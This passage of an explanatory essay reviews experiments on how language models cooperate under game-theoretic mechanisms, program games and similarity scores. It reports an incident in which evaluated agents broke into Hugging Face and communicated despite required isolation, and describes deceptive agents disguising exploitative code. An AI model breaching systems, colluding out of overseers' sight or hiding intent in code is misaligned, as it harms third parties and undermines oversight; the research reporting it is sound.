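|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
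| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 | 0.695 | 0.801 |
| **After selection** | 0.021 | 0.992 | – | – | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as Nash equilibrium predicts. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Newer models may behave differently, but greater capability alone seems unlikely to restore cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites work from 2025 in which models trained for stronger reasoning cooperated less.

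Contracting had the highest average score, but repetition did better in the trust game. The models usually designed useful mechanisms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, signing up was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators. Mediation scored lower than contracting mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to sign up with the winning mediator. Newer models may well have overcome this weakness.

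Contracts also moved points between players, sometimes very unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracting, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557. In the public goods game, it averaged 0.85 points, although a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by rejecting every contract and keeping its own point. Claude's results varied widely between the three runs, so the 0.85 figure is uncertain. If it is accurate, Claude got less than it could have guaranteed itself, which cannot happen in any equilibrium of this game.

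The last row of the table comes from a simulated population that began with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs became more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared from the population, and so did most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that cooperated successfully came to dominate. The simulation changed only the shares of the six models, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would survive the addition of a new model built to exploit the others. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, where players have no fixed opponents.

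### Cooperation that is already subgame perfect

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a result about games in which every player strictly prefers some outcome to one of the game's Nash equilibria. With any of the four mechanisms in place, players can reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if further rounds are likely enough.

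In their Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract could make a player who defects against a cooperator transfer 2 units of payoff to the cooperator. Each player would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other did. With mediation, both players can sign up with the same kind of mediator as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which punishes a player that stays out. If the vote selects some other proposal, both players ignore it and defect. The plan contains no empty threats because mutual defection is an equilibrium.

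Reputation is harder because players must be able to punish a defector without losing their own good name. A later partner can tell punishment from an unprovoked defection only by knowing the punished player's record. The proof therefore requires the full form of reputation and an unlimited history, but the models saw only three rounds. For limited histories, and for simple reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers only two of the mechanisms as the models played them, mediation and contracting.

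Even so, the theorem supports the standard reply to the claim that subgame perfection is too narrow for AI systems. Cooperation is subgame perfect once the game tree includes the proposals, the vote and the payments. The high scores for contracting are consistent with this.

The experiments do expose the opposite weakness, that subgame perfection allows too many outcomes. Rejecting every proposal and always defecting is also subgame perfect under all four mechanisms, so the concept is compatible with a score of 0 as well as 1. It cannot explain why the models averaged 0.801 with contracts but 0.227 with full reputation, which has the stronger theoretical guarantee.

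Tewolde suggests that the difference depends on how easily a model can understand what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past games. The models' behaviour under reputation fits this explanation, since they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple reputation, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, although a longer future should make cooperation easier to sustain. Newer models may handle long records better, so the low scores for reputation are among the results most likely to be out of date.

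The stag hunt served as a check, and the models averaged 4.96 out of 5 in it with simple reputation. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium of that game, so players don't have to deter each other from defecting. The average was lower with contracting, at 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble choosing the stag.

### Models that write their own commitments

The researchers' software enforced the contracts in these experiments, but in a program game the players write their own commitments as programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models could understand these programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated.

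OpenAI's o4-mini made correct predictions 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments and the strategies' names were disguised, and 84 per cent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 came close to this when they reasoned step by step. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. Later models probably score higher. But none of the strategies in the test were written to mislead the reader, and a player about to rely on a commitment cannot assume the same about the code it is reading.

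In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The programs could read each other's code while they played. After each match, each agent saw the opponent's program and rewrote its own. Each run lasted ten matches, and each pairing had ten runs.

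Each agent had one of three objectives. Some only had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some were allowed to deceive. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The score-maximising and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones somewhat, but the deceptive agents did not gain much more than their opponents. By GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only the deceptive agents used feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency.

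One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it, and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the prediction, under the uninformative name "score_after". A reader who relied on names and comments might have missed the prediction. But disguising the names doesn't change what a program does, and scrambling all the names lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

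The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and relied more on the history of play after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit for tat. Two tit-for-tat programs are not a program equilibrium in a match of known length, because a program that played tit for tat but defected in the tenth and final round would raise its payoff by 2. The cooperation therefore came more from repeated play, and from agents not looking for every profitable deviation, than from the conditional commitments that Tennenholtz described.

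Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on how it started. Either population is stable against the other two types, but a differently designed program might still invade it. Since all the agents used a single 2025 model, these results are weak evidence about what a stronger model would write.

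A separate test came closer to a program equilibrium. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring identical text. In ten matches of twenty rounds each, pairs of these programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The two programs had been written independently, so they could cooperate despite differences in their text, whereas one extra space is enough to stop Tennenholtz's program from cooperating. But the instructions recommended starting with cooperation, and the programs met only others written to the same instructions, so the test doesn't show whether an exploitative program could have done better against them.

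*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a technical report from December 2025, describes a more systematic way to search for program equilibria. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes one in response, and revises it based on the payoff and any errors from running it. The players take turns doing this. If neither can find an improvement, their programs are in equilibrium, at least among the programs the model can find.

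The report describes success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid, where the players mostly want the same thing and so have little need for binding commitments. The Prisoner's Dilemma would be a harder test for this method. The best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect, and the best reply to a program that always defects is also to defect. The search could therefore end in mutual defection unless one of the early programs cooperated only conditionally.

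### Cooperation without a binding commitment

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a preprint from August, describes how nine models, including versions of Gemini, Grok and Qwen, behaved when they received only a score for their similarity to the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation generally rose with the score, but by very different amounts across models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Similarity-based cooperation was much harder to achieve in the public goods game, which had more than two players.

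Some of the scores were arbitrary and served as random controls. According to Tewolde, models cooperated about as much with these scores as with scores based on a meaningful comparison of their decisions. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models.

This behaviour is not a similarity-based equilibrium, because an arbitrary score doesn't fall when a player defects. A player could defect whenever the score was high and exploit an opponent that trusted the score. Evidential decision theory doesn't justify the cooperation either if the model knows the score is arbitrary, because such a score is no evidence of what the other player will do. Anyone who controlled the score could also persuade a monitor to trust the system it watches. The preprint is recent, but the models differ so much that its results may not hold for the next generation.

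AI agents have also cooperated outside games of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents exchanged messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated, and that hundreds joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Duclaux and colleagues, citing METR and OpenAI, mention that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which appeared irrational for the individual agent.

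The incident doesn't test any solution concept, because nobody knows the agents' payoffs. Ending a run is a sacrifice only if the agent cares more about its own run than about a goal it shares with the others. If all the agents wanted the same thing, they were playing as a team, and ordinary Nash equilibrium could explain what they did. There is also no comparison group of agents that faced the same choices but couldn't communicate or commit.

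### An experiment that would separate the concepts

Researchers could learn more by having the same models play the same base game with and without a verified, irrevocable commitment. The comparison by Tewolde and colleagues comes closest to this, but besides adding a binding agreement, mediation and contracting had models propose a plan, read each other's proposals and vote. A control group could go through the same steps with a contract that nobody enforces. If this group cooperated just as often, the contract's binding force could not be the reason for the cooperation.

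The threat game and the trust game between Peter and Mary would be more revealing than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they show what a player does after the other has already moved. Suppose a model plays the Threatener or Mary without a commitment device, but the other player can read its plan before moving. The solution concepts then disagree:

| | Does Mary repay Peter's trust? | Does the Threatener carry out a failed threat? |
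|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | No | No |
| Perfect prediction equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes |

To observe a failed threat, the researchers would need some Targets that refuse, and they could program Targets to do so. The Threatener has to choose its response after the refusal, when dropping the threat would still save it 1 point. If the researchers asked it to fix its response in advance and then carried that response out automatically, the response would be a commitment.

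A model that repaid Peter might simply value fairness. To check this, the researchers could let a coin toss decide whether Peter trusts Mary, tell her that the coin decided, and see whether she still repays him.

In a second group, the Threatener could buy a device that carries out the threat automatically. Subgame perfection predicts that the Threatener will buy it at any price below 2. The concept would have passed the test if models dropped their threats without the device but bought it when they could. It would have failed if, without the device, they carried out threats that lowered their own payoff, and fairness or spite did not explain why.

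The Target must also be able to verify the device, for example by inspecting and running the code that will act after a refusal. Some Threateners should have a fake device that they can switch off. A Target that gave in to real and fake devices equally often would be responding to the announcement, just as some models responded to arbitrary similarity scores.
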